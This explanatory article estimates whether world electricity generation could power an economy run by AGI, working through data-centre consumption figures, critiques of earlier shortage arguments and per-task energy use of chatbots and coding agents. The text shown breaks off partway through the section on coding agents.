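# Electricity for an economy run by AGI: is world generation enough without neuromorphic hardware?

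## How much electricity does the world generate, and how much of it goes to AI?

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night. An economy that relied on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would have to keep a very large number of those computers running. Some writers have concluded that the world generates too little electricity for this, and that an AGI economy will have to wait for neuromorphic hardware. Neuromorphic chips borrow from the brain by computing where data is stored, by working only when a signal arrives, or both. Today's AI chips, mostly graphics processors, keep most of their memory apart from their arithmetic units.

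In its simplest form the question is a division:

number of AI workers = electricity available to AI ÷ electricity each AI worker uses

Here, an AI worker is the amount of AI work that replaces one full-time human worker, however many programs or chips that takes. A smaller unit, the workday-equivalent, is AI output that would take a person eight hours to produce, and 250 of them make a working year. The electricity each AI worker uses is harder to estimate than the electricity available, because it depends on the task, the model and the chip. Estimates of the electricity available rely mostly on energy statistics, which are fairly reliable apart from one large disagreement and one common confusion.

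### Units and terms

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, in watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that an average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 1.2 kilowatts. For a country or the world, the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours. A power station running at one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) all year, or 8,760 hours, would produce 8.76 TWh.

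AI uses electricity at two stages, training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting it in the process. Ostrovsky gives a figure of around 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a recent leading model. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Language models, which chatbots and coding assistants are built on, take in and produce text as tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, so the amount of inference a job needs is usually measured in tokens.

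Only inference replaces human labour, but training and research draw on the same electricity supply. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies spend many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. Some of the electricity that goes to AI will therefore not run AI workers, and a careful calculation has to subtract it before dividing the supply among them.

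### World generation and consumption

The world generated 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the data behind *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a report by the energy think tank Ember. Coal supplied 10,476 TWh and renewables 10,730 TWh. Total generation averaged about 3,600 gigawatts over the year. One percent of it is about 318 TWh a year, or a steady 36 gigawatts.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI worker drew one kilowatt around the clock, a little less than the American household above. One percent of the world's electricity would then run 36 million AI workers, and all of it would run 3.6 billion. If each worker drew a tenth of a kilowatt, these numbers would be ten times larger, and at ten kilowatts they would be ten times smaller.

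The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, gives a lower total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, about 10% less than Ember's figure for generation. Most of the difference is electricity that power stations produce but customers never receive. The IEA's *Monthly Electricity Statistics* (2025) calculates final consumption by adjusting production for imports and exports (which cancel out worldwide), then subtracting the electricity used to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs and the losses in wires and transformers. Power stations also use electricity to run their own pumps, fans and fuel-handling equipment. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026) counts this "own use" in gross production but not in net production.

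The two totals differ by nearly 3,200 TWh, several times what all the world's data centres use. Data centre consumption is measured where the customer receives the electricity, so each TWh a data centre takes from the grid needs roughly 1.1 TWh of generation. That 10% difference matters little when dividing either total by the electricity each AI worker uses, because nobody knows that figure to within anything close to 10%.

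Electricity is also only part of the energy people use. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* puts it at 21% of final energy consumption in 2025, rising to 24% in 2030. Final energy is energy as it reaches the user, such as petrol in the tank or current at the socket. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* on the climate news site Carbon Brief, give about 22%.

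Primary energy is a wider measure than electricity because it includes the energy in fuels before they are burned. The *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), an annual compilation from the Energy Institute, the professional body for energy workers, puts the total at more than 600 exajoules in 2025. At 278 TWh per exajoule, that is about 167,000 TWh, more than five times world electricity generation. Much of this energy could not be turned into electricity. Evans and Nam point out that about two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels ends up as waste heat, and fuel sent to power stations instead of engines and boilers would also suffer heavy losses. Still, the present output of power stations reflects how the world now uses its energy, not a physical limit.

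### What data centres use

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that all data centres consumed 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That is 1.5% of world generation, or an average of 55 gigawatts. Ember estimates that world electricity demand rose by 849 TWh in the same year.

Most of what data centres do is unrelated to AGI. The 485 TWh covers email, video, banking, company databases and everything else that runs on servers. The IEA reports AI-focused centres separately. Their consumption rose by 50% in 2025, while the total for all data centres rose by 17%. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused centres to triple by 2030, when the total reaches about 950 TWh. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, gives a projection of 40% growth for conventional centres over the same five years.

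Those figures are enough to work out how much the AI-focused centres used in 2025. Call it *a*. The conventional ones then used 485 − *a*, and the 2030 total must satisfy

3*a* + 1.4 × (485 − *a*) = 950

which gives *a* of about 170 TWh. Both multipliers are round numbers, so the true figure could lie anywhere from roughly 140 to 200 TWh. The growth rates offer a check. If AI-focused centres used 170 TWh after growing by 50%, they added about 57 TWh during 2025, out of some 70 TWh that all data centres added. That leaves conventional centres growing by 4 or 5%, which is believable. On these numbers AI-focused centres took about half of one percent of the world's electricity in 2025, an average of 19 gigawatts, and accounted for around four-fifths of the growth in data-centre demand.

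### A disagreement of 300 TWh

The Energy Institute's figure is much higher. Its 2026 *Statistical Review*, the first edition to include data centres, reported that they consumed 788 TWh in 2025, 40% of it in the United States. Evans and Nam describe this as 2% of world electricity demand, although it is closer to 2.5% of Ember's total.

The review's summary gives no method for the 788 TWh figure. It lists the IEA among its data providers, which makes the figure harder to explain. Comparing the figure with other estimates narrows the possible explanations somewhat.

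The two organisations roughly agree on how fast consumption is rising. The Energy Institute estimates that it rose by 130 TWh in 2025, an increase of 20%, close to the IEA's 17%. The research firm BloombergNEF also estimates growth of 20%, and City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* reports the firm's total for 2025 as 500 TWh, almost the same as the IEA's. The three estimates therefore differ mainly on total consumption, where the Energy Institute is the outlier.

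Its estimate for the United States is also higher than others. Forty percent of 788 TWh is 315 TWh. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, lists the three estimates of US data center consumption that he considers reliable: 176 TWh for 2023 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 183 TWh for 2024 from the IEA, and 177 to 192 TWh for 2024 from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. A year of 20% growth from EPRI's upper figure would give 230 TWh, still 85 TWh lower.

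These agreements are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the Berkeley and IEA estimates share a method. Berkeley starts from shipments of computing equipment and makes assumptions about how heavily the machines are used and how much cooling they need. The IEA extends that method to the rest of the world. EPRI starts from lists of existing and announced data centres, so its figure is a more independent check. In 2022, Mytton reviewed 258 published estimates of data-centre energy and found only two sources he could rely on. He regards the Berkeley, IEA and EPRI estimates as credible but calls them proxies.

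The Energy Institute's total may be higher than the others because it covers more, such as small server rooms, telecoms equipment or cryptocurrency mining. It may also be calculated from capacity, on the assumption that data centres run near their limits. That second explanation seems doubtful on its own, because BloombergNEF counts 84 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, which would use 736 TWh if they ran at full power all year, less than the Energy Institute's total. The assumption could still produce the higher total if the 84 gigawatts leaves out cooling. A wider boundary or a longer list of buildings seems the likelier cause, but this is inference. The IEA's figure is safer to use because its method is public and BloombergNEF's figure is close to it.

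Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity by one estimate and 2.5% by another. The choice between these estimates makes little difference to the question of whether the world generates enough electricity for an economy run by AGI.

The United States accounted for 40% of data centres' electricity use, China for 26% and Europe for 18%, according to Energy Institute figures cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. By that count, data centres used 7% of the electricity generated in the United States. A country or a single grid can run short of electricity even if the world generates enough.

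### Rated capacity and actual consumption

News reports about AI and energy tend to give figures in gigawatts, usually for the maximum power that equipment could draw. In one of the best-known figures, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power.

Epoch AI starts with quarterly chip sales from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei since early 2022. It estimates part of the last quarter of 2025 by extending earlier growth. It multiplies the number of each chip by the chip's thermal design power, the most it can handle at peak use, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to account for the rest of the server, network equipment, power conversion and cooling. Chips therefore account for only about 12 of the 30 gigawatts, which is consistent with Ostrovsky's remark that less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches them.

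Thirty gigawatts running for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 263 TWh, about one and a half times the 170 TWh that follows from the IEA's figures. Much of the gap arises because the stock was growing fast and reached 30 gigawatts, if it was all plugged in, only on the last day of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled during 2025. Power will have grown more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt, and according to Ostrovsky, data-centre power requirements roughly double each year. If power doubled smoothly from 15 to 30 gigawatts, it averaged about 22 gigawatts over the year, or 190 TWh. If it tripled from 10, it averaged 18 gigawatts, or 160 TWh.

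Timing alone is enough to explain the gap. But the 190 TWh figure assumes that chips run at their rated limit all year, and in practice some are idle, in warehouses, or under repair. BloombergNEF's figures imply that data centres in general used about 68% of the electricity their capacity would allow, or somewhat more if the 84 gigawatts is a year-end count. Applying 68% to 190 TWh gives about 130 TWh, which is below the IEA-based figure.

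The IEA's category might be larger because an AI-focused data centre also holds storage and conventional processors for other jobs, and because some of its AI chips predate 2022. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, though it doubts that including them would change much. However, some AI chips are in conventional data centres, which the IEA's category would miss. The evidence suggests that AI used between 130 and 200 TWh in 2025, or 0.4 to 0.6% of world generation.

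| 2025 | TWh a year | Average gigawatts | Share of world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World generation (Ember) | 31,779 | 3,628 | 100% |
| World consumption (IEA) | 28,600 | 3,265 | 90% |
| All data centres (Energy Institute) | 788 | 90 | 2.5% |
| All data centres (BloombergNEF, in City AM) | 500 | 57 | 1.6% |
| All data centres (IEA) | 485 | 55 | 1.5% |
| Year-end AI chips, if run flat out for a year (Epoch AI) | 263 | 30 | 0.8% |
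| AI-focused data centres (worked out from IEA and Kauf) | about 170 | 19 | 0.5% |

### The largest sites in late 2026

In July 2026 Ostrovsky put AI's worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. If AI's power capacity doubled again over 2026, as it has roughly been doing, it would be near 60 gigawatts by year-end, though this is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. Running at 70% of its rating, that capacity would use about 370 TWh in a year, or 1.2% of 2025 generation.

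Individual sites are easier to observe because large cooling plants are easy to see from above. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2026, it listed the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, first at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

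These figures are for IT power, meaning the computing hardware without its cooling. To estimate a whole facility's peak power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. By this method, New Carlisle would need a little over 1.2 gigawatts. Running continuously at that power, it would use 11 TWh a year, and 29 such campuses would use one percent of the world's electricity. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates are also of capacity, so actual use will be lower.

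Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest planned campus in the ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts the same year. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, so they are a poor guide to the total.

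### Projections for 2030

The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. If AI-focused centres triple their use from 170 TWh, they will account for about 510 TWh of that total. This would be growth of about 25% a year over five years, half the rate of 2025. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, projected that electricity use would grow by 30% a year for AI servers and 9% for conventional servers. Despite the boom in investment, the agency has kept its central projection close to the 2025 one because shortages of grid connections, turbines, transformers and memory chips make faster growth less likely in the near term. It thinks consumption could exceed its central projection after 2030.

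Epoch AI's trend lines are well above this. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if growth continues. At 70% of capacity, they would use about 610 TWh a year. The IEA projects 426 TWh in 2030 for all American data centres, including those not used for AI. EPRI's range for the same year is 383 to 793 TWh, which includes both figures. Mytton distrusts the upper end of that range because operators have always had good financial reasons to cut their electricity use.

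If AI reaches the extrapolated 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026, it will already be at more than two-thirds of the IEA's 2030 level, so either growth will slow soon or, as seems quite possible, the IEA's projection is too low. Even if the American 100 gigawatts arrived on time and ran at full power all year, it would use 876 TWh, or 2.6% of the 33,600 TWh the IEA expects the world to consume in 2030.

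## Why have some writers concluded that there is too little electricity for AGI?

AI used about half of one percent of the world's electricity in 2025. Writers who expect a shortage estimate how much electricity a human-level AI would use, then multiply that by the number of such AIs they think an AGI economy would run. Their conclusions depend almost entirely on the first estimate, which ranges from a kilowatt-hour for a small puzzle to hundreds of trillions of watts for a single mind.

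### Chatbot exchanges and o3 puzzles

In March 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and its risks, asked whether the world had enough energy for AGI to take off. The author took world electricity generation to be 30,000 TWh a year and assumed that one exchange with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, used 3 watt-hours. On that basis the world could sustain at most 10^15 exchanges a year. That would serve 33 billion users, each making a hundred exchanges a day, 300 days a year.

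The division is wrong by a factor of ten. Thirty thousand TWh is 3 × 10^16 watt-hours, which gives 10^16 exchanges and 330 billion users. Even the mistaken answer was about four times the world's population, so it doesn't seem to show a shortage, although the author's real concern was that smarter models would use more electricity. The figure of 3 watt-hours was probably also too high. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* assumes 10^14 arithmetic operations per query. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 10% of its top speed needs about a second for that. Including its share of servers and cooling, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, so the query uses about 0.4 watt-hours.

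The author's second post, *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, uses a puzzle from ARC-AGI as its unit of work. ARC-AGI is a test of small grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, apparently used more than 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) on each puzzle. At 1 kWh each, 30,000 TWh a year would power 30 trillion such tasks.

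About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and at 250 days a year they work 900 billion days, so the world's electricity would cover 33 tasks for every workday. The author concludes that electricity is scarce only by also guessing that a human-level task would use at least a hundred times as much electricity as one of o3's did. At a hundred times as much, the total drops to 300 billion tasks a year, or one for every three workdays.

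The author gave some reasons for the guess but no calculation. Within one generation of OpenAI's models, raising the score on the original ARC-AGI test from 10% to 75% increased the cost per task 5,000 times, from 4 cents to $200. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 still solved only 4% of tasks, so the author expected costs to rise steeply again. But the author also found that moving to the next generation, from o1 to o3-mini, cut costs by a factor of 20 to 28 with no loss of ability. (The post originally gave these two factors as 500 and at most seven, and the author corrected both.) A forecast of what AGI will cost needs to account for both trends, but the hundredfold guess relies on the first.

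The author then compared the result with the energy industry, which employed about 67 million people in 2022. Three hundred billion tasks a year is about 820 million a day, or 12 for each energy worker. An AI civilisation might therefore use the world's whole electricity supply to do roughly as much work as people now do to produce the world's energy. The author concluded from this that AGI would need "discoveries in neuromorphic calculations" before it could run the world. The post doesn't estimate how much electricity neuromorphic hardware would save, so readers can't tell whether it would be enough, even if they accept the hundredfold guess.

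A puzzle is also an awkward unit of work, which weakens the optimistic reading too. A ten-year-old can solve one of the original ARC-AGI tasks in about four minutes, so 33 of them fill little more than two hours of a working day. At 1 kWh per puzzle, all the world's electricity would replace only about a quarter of human labour. That figure is far too low for o3's best result. Babis's *OpenAI o3* estimated that a single high-performance run emitted about 635 kg of carbon dioxide, at 0.37 kg per kWh, which implies about 1,700 kWh.

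The way o3 worked explains most of that. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, is quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* as saying that the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Babis's estimate implies that each attempt used about 1.7 kWh. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that it could pay people about $5 a task to solve the same puzzles, and that they would use a few cents' worth of energy. OpenAI was showing how far extra computing could raise a score, and the cost of such scores has since fallen steeply. The result is poor evidence of how much electricity a routine job needs.

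Readers made much the same point at the time. One told the author to allow for exponential growth in both computing and efficiency. Another cited METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR had found that models cost far less than people on the tasks they finish, including longer ones. The reader also suggested that the ARC-AGI results might only show that the first model with a new ability is very expensive to run. The author answered that METR's comparison left out failed runs, which might raise the cost of eight-hour tasks tenfold. That is a reasonable concern about cost, but most of the price of a task is not for electricity. At the 7 cents per kWh that Babis assumes, $200 would buy about 2,700 kWh.

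Efficiency gains alone do not show that there will be enough electricity. An online post, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, lists several ways to reduce the energy used per unit of useful work, including better chips, fuller use of them and more specialised models, and asks whether all of these together can keep pace with large-scale deployment. But the LessWrong argument does not show a shortage even if its assumptions are right. A short follow-up, *How many times faster can the AGI advance the science*, supposes that an AGI with all the world's energy would be equivalent to tens of millions of scientists, then asks whether it would speed up progress at all. It also puts the number of physicists at around a million, so tens of millions of extra scientists would be an enormous change.

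### An estimate from brain simulation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, arrive at a far larger number. Their subject is superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, and they estimate its power demand with what they call the Erasi equation:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one. With 8 billion people and an f of 2.7 × 10^13,

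12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

This is about two trillion times average world generation and about 2% of the Sun's output. The estimate for a system that only has to beat one person is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 270 times world generation.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan multiply the power by ten for a whole mouse brain of 100 million neurons, then by a thousand for a human brain, to get 2.7 gigawatts. Dividing that by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, but they print 9 × 10^8, four times as much, and show no step that would explain the difference. They then multiply by 3 × 10^4 because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. With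 the division corrected, f is about 6.8 × 10^12.

The estimate exceeds the world's electricity supply by twelve orders of magnitude, and neither correcting the slip nor changing G and s brings it within that supply. An AGI economy needs AI workers who each do one person's job, rather than one mind three times as clever as all humanity, so G becomes the number of workers and s can be 1. The world's present generation would give each of 3.6 billion AI workers about a kilowatt, which corresponds to an f of about 80. The answer therefore depends on whether f is nearer to 80 or to 7 trillion.

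Stiefel and Coggan defend their value with the premise that a machine can equal human intelligence only by performing computation as complex as the brain's, at the same rate. "No clever codes will produce the same output as a human brain does," they write. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure, and allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. They compare an ox with a car, which have very different designs but do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. The comparison seems to weaken their argument, because the car only has to supply the force on the cart, not reproduce the chemistry of the ox's muscles. A computer that simulated those muscles molecule by molecule would use vastly more energy than either the ox or the car.

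The method gives the opposite result when it is reversed to measure how efficiently a brain does a chip's arithmetic. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers spends 120 joules of brain energy on one operation. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 in ordinary use performs about 10^14 operations a second on 1,500 watts, or 1.5 × 10^-11 joules per operation. By this test the chip is 8 × 10^12 times more efficient than the brain, almost exactly the corrected f with the roles exchanged. Both results show that brains and chips are very inefficient at imitating each other's smallest steps, which is compatible with almost any ratio between the energy each needs to write a report or fix a program.

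Current AI systems provide a more direct test. At the corrected f, a computer needs about 800 watts to match one neuron. A typical laptop processor, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 150 watts, would therefore match about a fifth of a neuron. Yet Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, reports a study in which language models small enough to run locally accurately answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions. The world's AI-focused data centres used an average of 19 gigawatts in 2025, which would match about 23 million neurons, or a quarter of a mouse brain. With the thousandfold saving that Stiefel and Coggan allow, they would match a quarter of one human brain. Yet those data centres were answering questions and writing software for hundreds of millions of people.

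Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this. They reserve the word "intelligence" for systems that match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation, so they do not count success in limited domains. Even if we accept that definition, the limited domains now include a good deal of paid work, and chips do that work with a minute fraction of the power the premise requires. For electricity to be the barrier, the abilities still missing would have to use millions or billions of times more power than those already achieved, and they give no reason to expect this. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues instead that modest hardware would be enough for human-level AGI at 20% of human speed or better.

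The paper offers little support for neuromorphic chips. It argues that microchips of any kind will probably fail, and suggests moving beyond "today's neuromorphic strategies" to machines built from large organic molecules, perhaps with the help of synthetic biology.

### AGI at $25 an hour by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make a much more careful argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, while Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They call AGI "transformative" if it costs no more than human labour, which they take to be about $25 an hour. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates to get 0.4%. Two of the ten steps involve electricity. They give a 16% chance that the cost of running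 AGI falls below $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that the world then builds enough chips and power stations.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, like Stiefel and Coggan, begin with the brain. An earlier estimate put the brain's computation at 10^15 operations a second, counting one for each firing of each synapse (the junctions between neurons). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this a thousandfold because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to predict the behaviour of one real neuron. They raise it another hundredfold because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, computes at each of those opportunities, whether or not it fires. That gives 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, near the top of the range of published estimates.

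At the upper figure, one AGI would need a million H100s. They would draw more than a gigawatt, and the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. A hundred million such AGIs would use 10^17 watts, comparable to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not expect anyone to run AGI this way. They consider four ways to make up the missing factor of 100,000. They give vastly cheaper energy less than a 1% chance, and the same for transistors that use vastly less energy. They think better circuit design might bring a factor of seven in 15 years, and are willing to consider a factor of a hundred. The last possibility is that AGI needs far less computation than a brain, and they are more than 99% sure that if cheap AGI exists by 2043, this will be the reason. They put the chance that any successor to the transistor is running AGI by 2043 at about 0.3%, but that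 estimate excludes neuromorphic chips made of ordinary transistors.

They admit that nobody knows how much less computation would be enough. They give a 10% chance to each of ten values, from 10^16 operations a second or less to 10^25 or more. They combine these with their odds for hardware, which are 98% that computing becomes at least ten times cheaper and 48% that it becomes at least a hundred times cheaper. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour add up to 16%, and nearly all of that comes from the two lowest values, 10^16 and 10^17. If 10^16 operations a second were enough, their hardware odds would give about a 98% chance of getting below $25 an hour. So the 16% is largely a result of spreading the odds evenly, and evidence about how much computation real AI systems need should change it a great deal.

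Critics offered such evidence soon after the paper appeared. One pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. Another argued that the paper's method overestimates the computation needed for self-driving cars. Even if driving occupies only a tenth of the brain, and software can do the job with a thousandth of the computation the brain uses, the method implies about 10^16 operations a second, while the cars of 2023 used about 10^14. The pair called this an excellent argument, but replied that the cars coped badly with new cities and odd situations and so were not doing the whole job. They also accepted that lowering their brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

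### The thousand power stations

For the second step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose that AGI does a tenth of the world's work, equivalent to 500 million people. They assume 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for each AI and chips a hundred times as efficient as the H100. Running the AIs would then take 30 to 3,000 one-gigawatt power stations, or 60 watts to 6 kilowatts for each person replaced. The lower figure of 30 gigawatts matches Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

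Training widens the range. The paper's table gives between 2 and 100,000 power stations. The text puts the upper end at 10,000, but the inputs support the table. Because the uncertainty is so large, the authors again weight the possibilities equally, giving one-seventh to each row below, and for each they guess the odds that the world could build that much power for AI in time.

| Power AGI needs (gigawatts) | Share of average world generation in 2025 | Odds that the world supplies it |
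|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | under 0.03% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 276% | 5% |
| Over 10,000 | over 276% | under 1% |

The average is 57%. A similar table for silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, averages 51%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a world that needs many chips also needs a lot of power, so they combine the two tables row by row and get 46%.

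Some of these odds already look low. AI's power capacity has passed the 10-gigawatt row, and if it reaches the extrapolated 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026, it will be more than halfway to the next row with 17 years left. The 33% for 1,000 gigawatts is easier to defend. The authors calculate that if solar installations kept growing by 20% a year, they could add more than 1,000 gigawatts of average output every year by 2043. They weigh this against the difficulty of concentrating power around a few giant training sites, and competition from cars, heating and industry as these switch to electricity.

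The most common objection was to multiplying the probabilities. Some critics called this the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which listing enough steps and giving each a modest probability can make almost anything look unlikely. The steps are also correlated. Progress that made AI work cheap would attract the money to build chips and power stations, and would reduce how many the world needed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that every probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and that the 46% would otherwise be much lower.

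The paper's tables suggest that its electricity estimate doesn't fully account for its earlier assumption that AGI costs less than $25 an hour. In practically every combination that meets this condition, running AGI for a tenth of the world's work takes about 300 gigawatts (8% of world generation) or less, provided that the energy needed for computation falls as fast as its cost, as the paper assumes for its future chip. AI workers that used much more electricity would be too expensive to meet the $25 condition. Yet the table above gives a three-in-seven chance that AGI would need 1,000 gigawatts or more.

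Only training could make up the difference, and the training estimate is the paper's least reliable number. It assumes the equivalent of a thousand new training runs a year, each requiring between about 30 and 3 million times as many operations as a recent leading model. A company that has trained one AI doctor can copy it as often as it likes, without training each copy separately as human doctors must be. The paper allows for some sharing between runs, but it still assumes one full run for every billion hours of work.

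Another critic noticed that the list includes events that could delay AGI, such as wars and depressions, but none that could speed it up. Adding three hypothetical accelerating events, each with a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, raised the answer from 0.4% to 14%. The pair called this a very reasonable change. Removing the limit on power stations while keeping every other number the same would raise the answer from 0.40% to 0.44%.

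## How much electricity does a day of AI work take?

Predictions of a shortage relied on estimates based on grid puzzles or the brain. Better evidence is now available. Engineers have published logs of what their coding agents did over weeks of ordinary work, and a testing firm has measured the power such agents draw. AI companies still disclose little about energy, so every figure for a full day's work includes at least one guess about what happens inside a data centre.

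### From a chatbot reply to an agent's task

A short chatbot reply uses about a third of a watt-hour (Wh). In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) gathered 134 published estimates of how much energy AI tasks use and adjusted them all to cover the AI chips, the rest of the server, and the building's cooling and power supply. Estimates for a short reply range from 0.03 Wh, for a small open model, to 3.3 Wh, a 2023 figure close to the 3 Wh that the LessWrong author assumed for GPT-3. Five estimates for the default versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for a typical large service, range only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

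In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) estimate a median of 0.31 Wh for large services. They calculate that some well-known public figures are 4 to 20 times too high because those figures are based on conditions unlike those of a commercial service. Estimates also depend on what they include. Google measured 0.24 Wh for its median Gemini text prompt, but 0.10 Wh when it counted only the chips working on the answer.

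Longer tasks use far more. These are Bahi's central estimates:

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot reply | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Reply about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |
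| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 |

According to the IEA, reasoning, video and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Bahi's figures for video and agents are in that range, but a typical reasoning answer takes far less. The most demanding reasoning answers come closer. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on the carbon emissions of agents, cites 33.8 Wh for OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning hard about a 10,000-token prompt, about a hundred times as much as a short reply.

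Reasoning uses more electricity mainly because the model generates more tokens. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in which extended thinking produced 21 to 75% more tokens per problem, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

Agents use even more electricity because they work in a loop. The model reads the request, calls a tool such as a file search or a test run, reads the result, and repeats. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) suggests that one request might trigger 50 calls to the model. The software sends the whole conversation again at every step, so if the model opens a file in the morning, it may have read that file hundreds of times by evening.

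Data centres save electricity by caching, or storing, the intermediate results from text the model has already processed. Cached text still takes a little electricity, because the chip has to read the stored results for every new token the model generates.

Energy use also depends on the size of the model and the design of the agent. *AgentStop* (2026) found that a small model on consumer hardware wasted about 3 Wh on each coding task it failed, a fiftieth of Bahi's figure for a task given to a commercial agent. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found in its tests that energy use generally rose as the arrangement of agents became more complex.

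### A working day with coding agents

The last two rows of Bahi's table come from two people's records of their own work. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, started from Epoch AI's estimate that a query with 100,000 tokens of input and a short answer uses 40 Wh. He assumed that the energy used per token is proportional to Anthropic's price, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, while a cached token costs a tenth as much. That gives 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, 1,950 per million output tokens and 39 per million cached tokens. His median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 24 requests, processed 592,000 tokens and used about 41 Wh. The two or three agents he ran at once for a few hours on a typical working day used 1.3 kWh in total.

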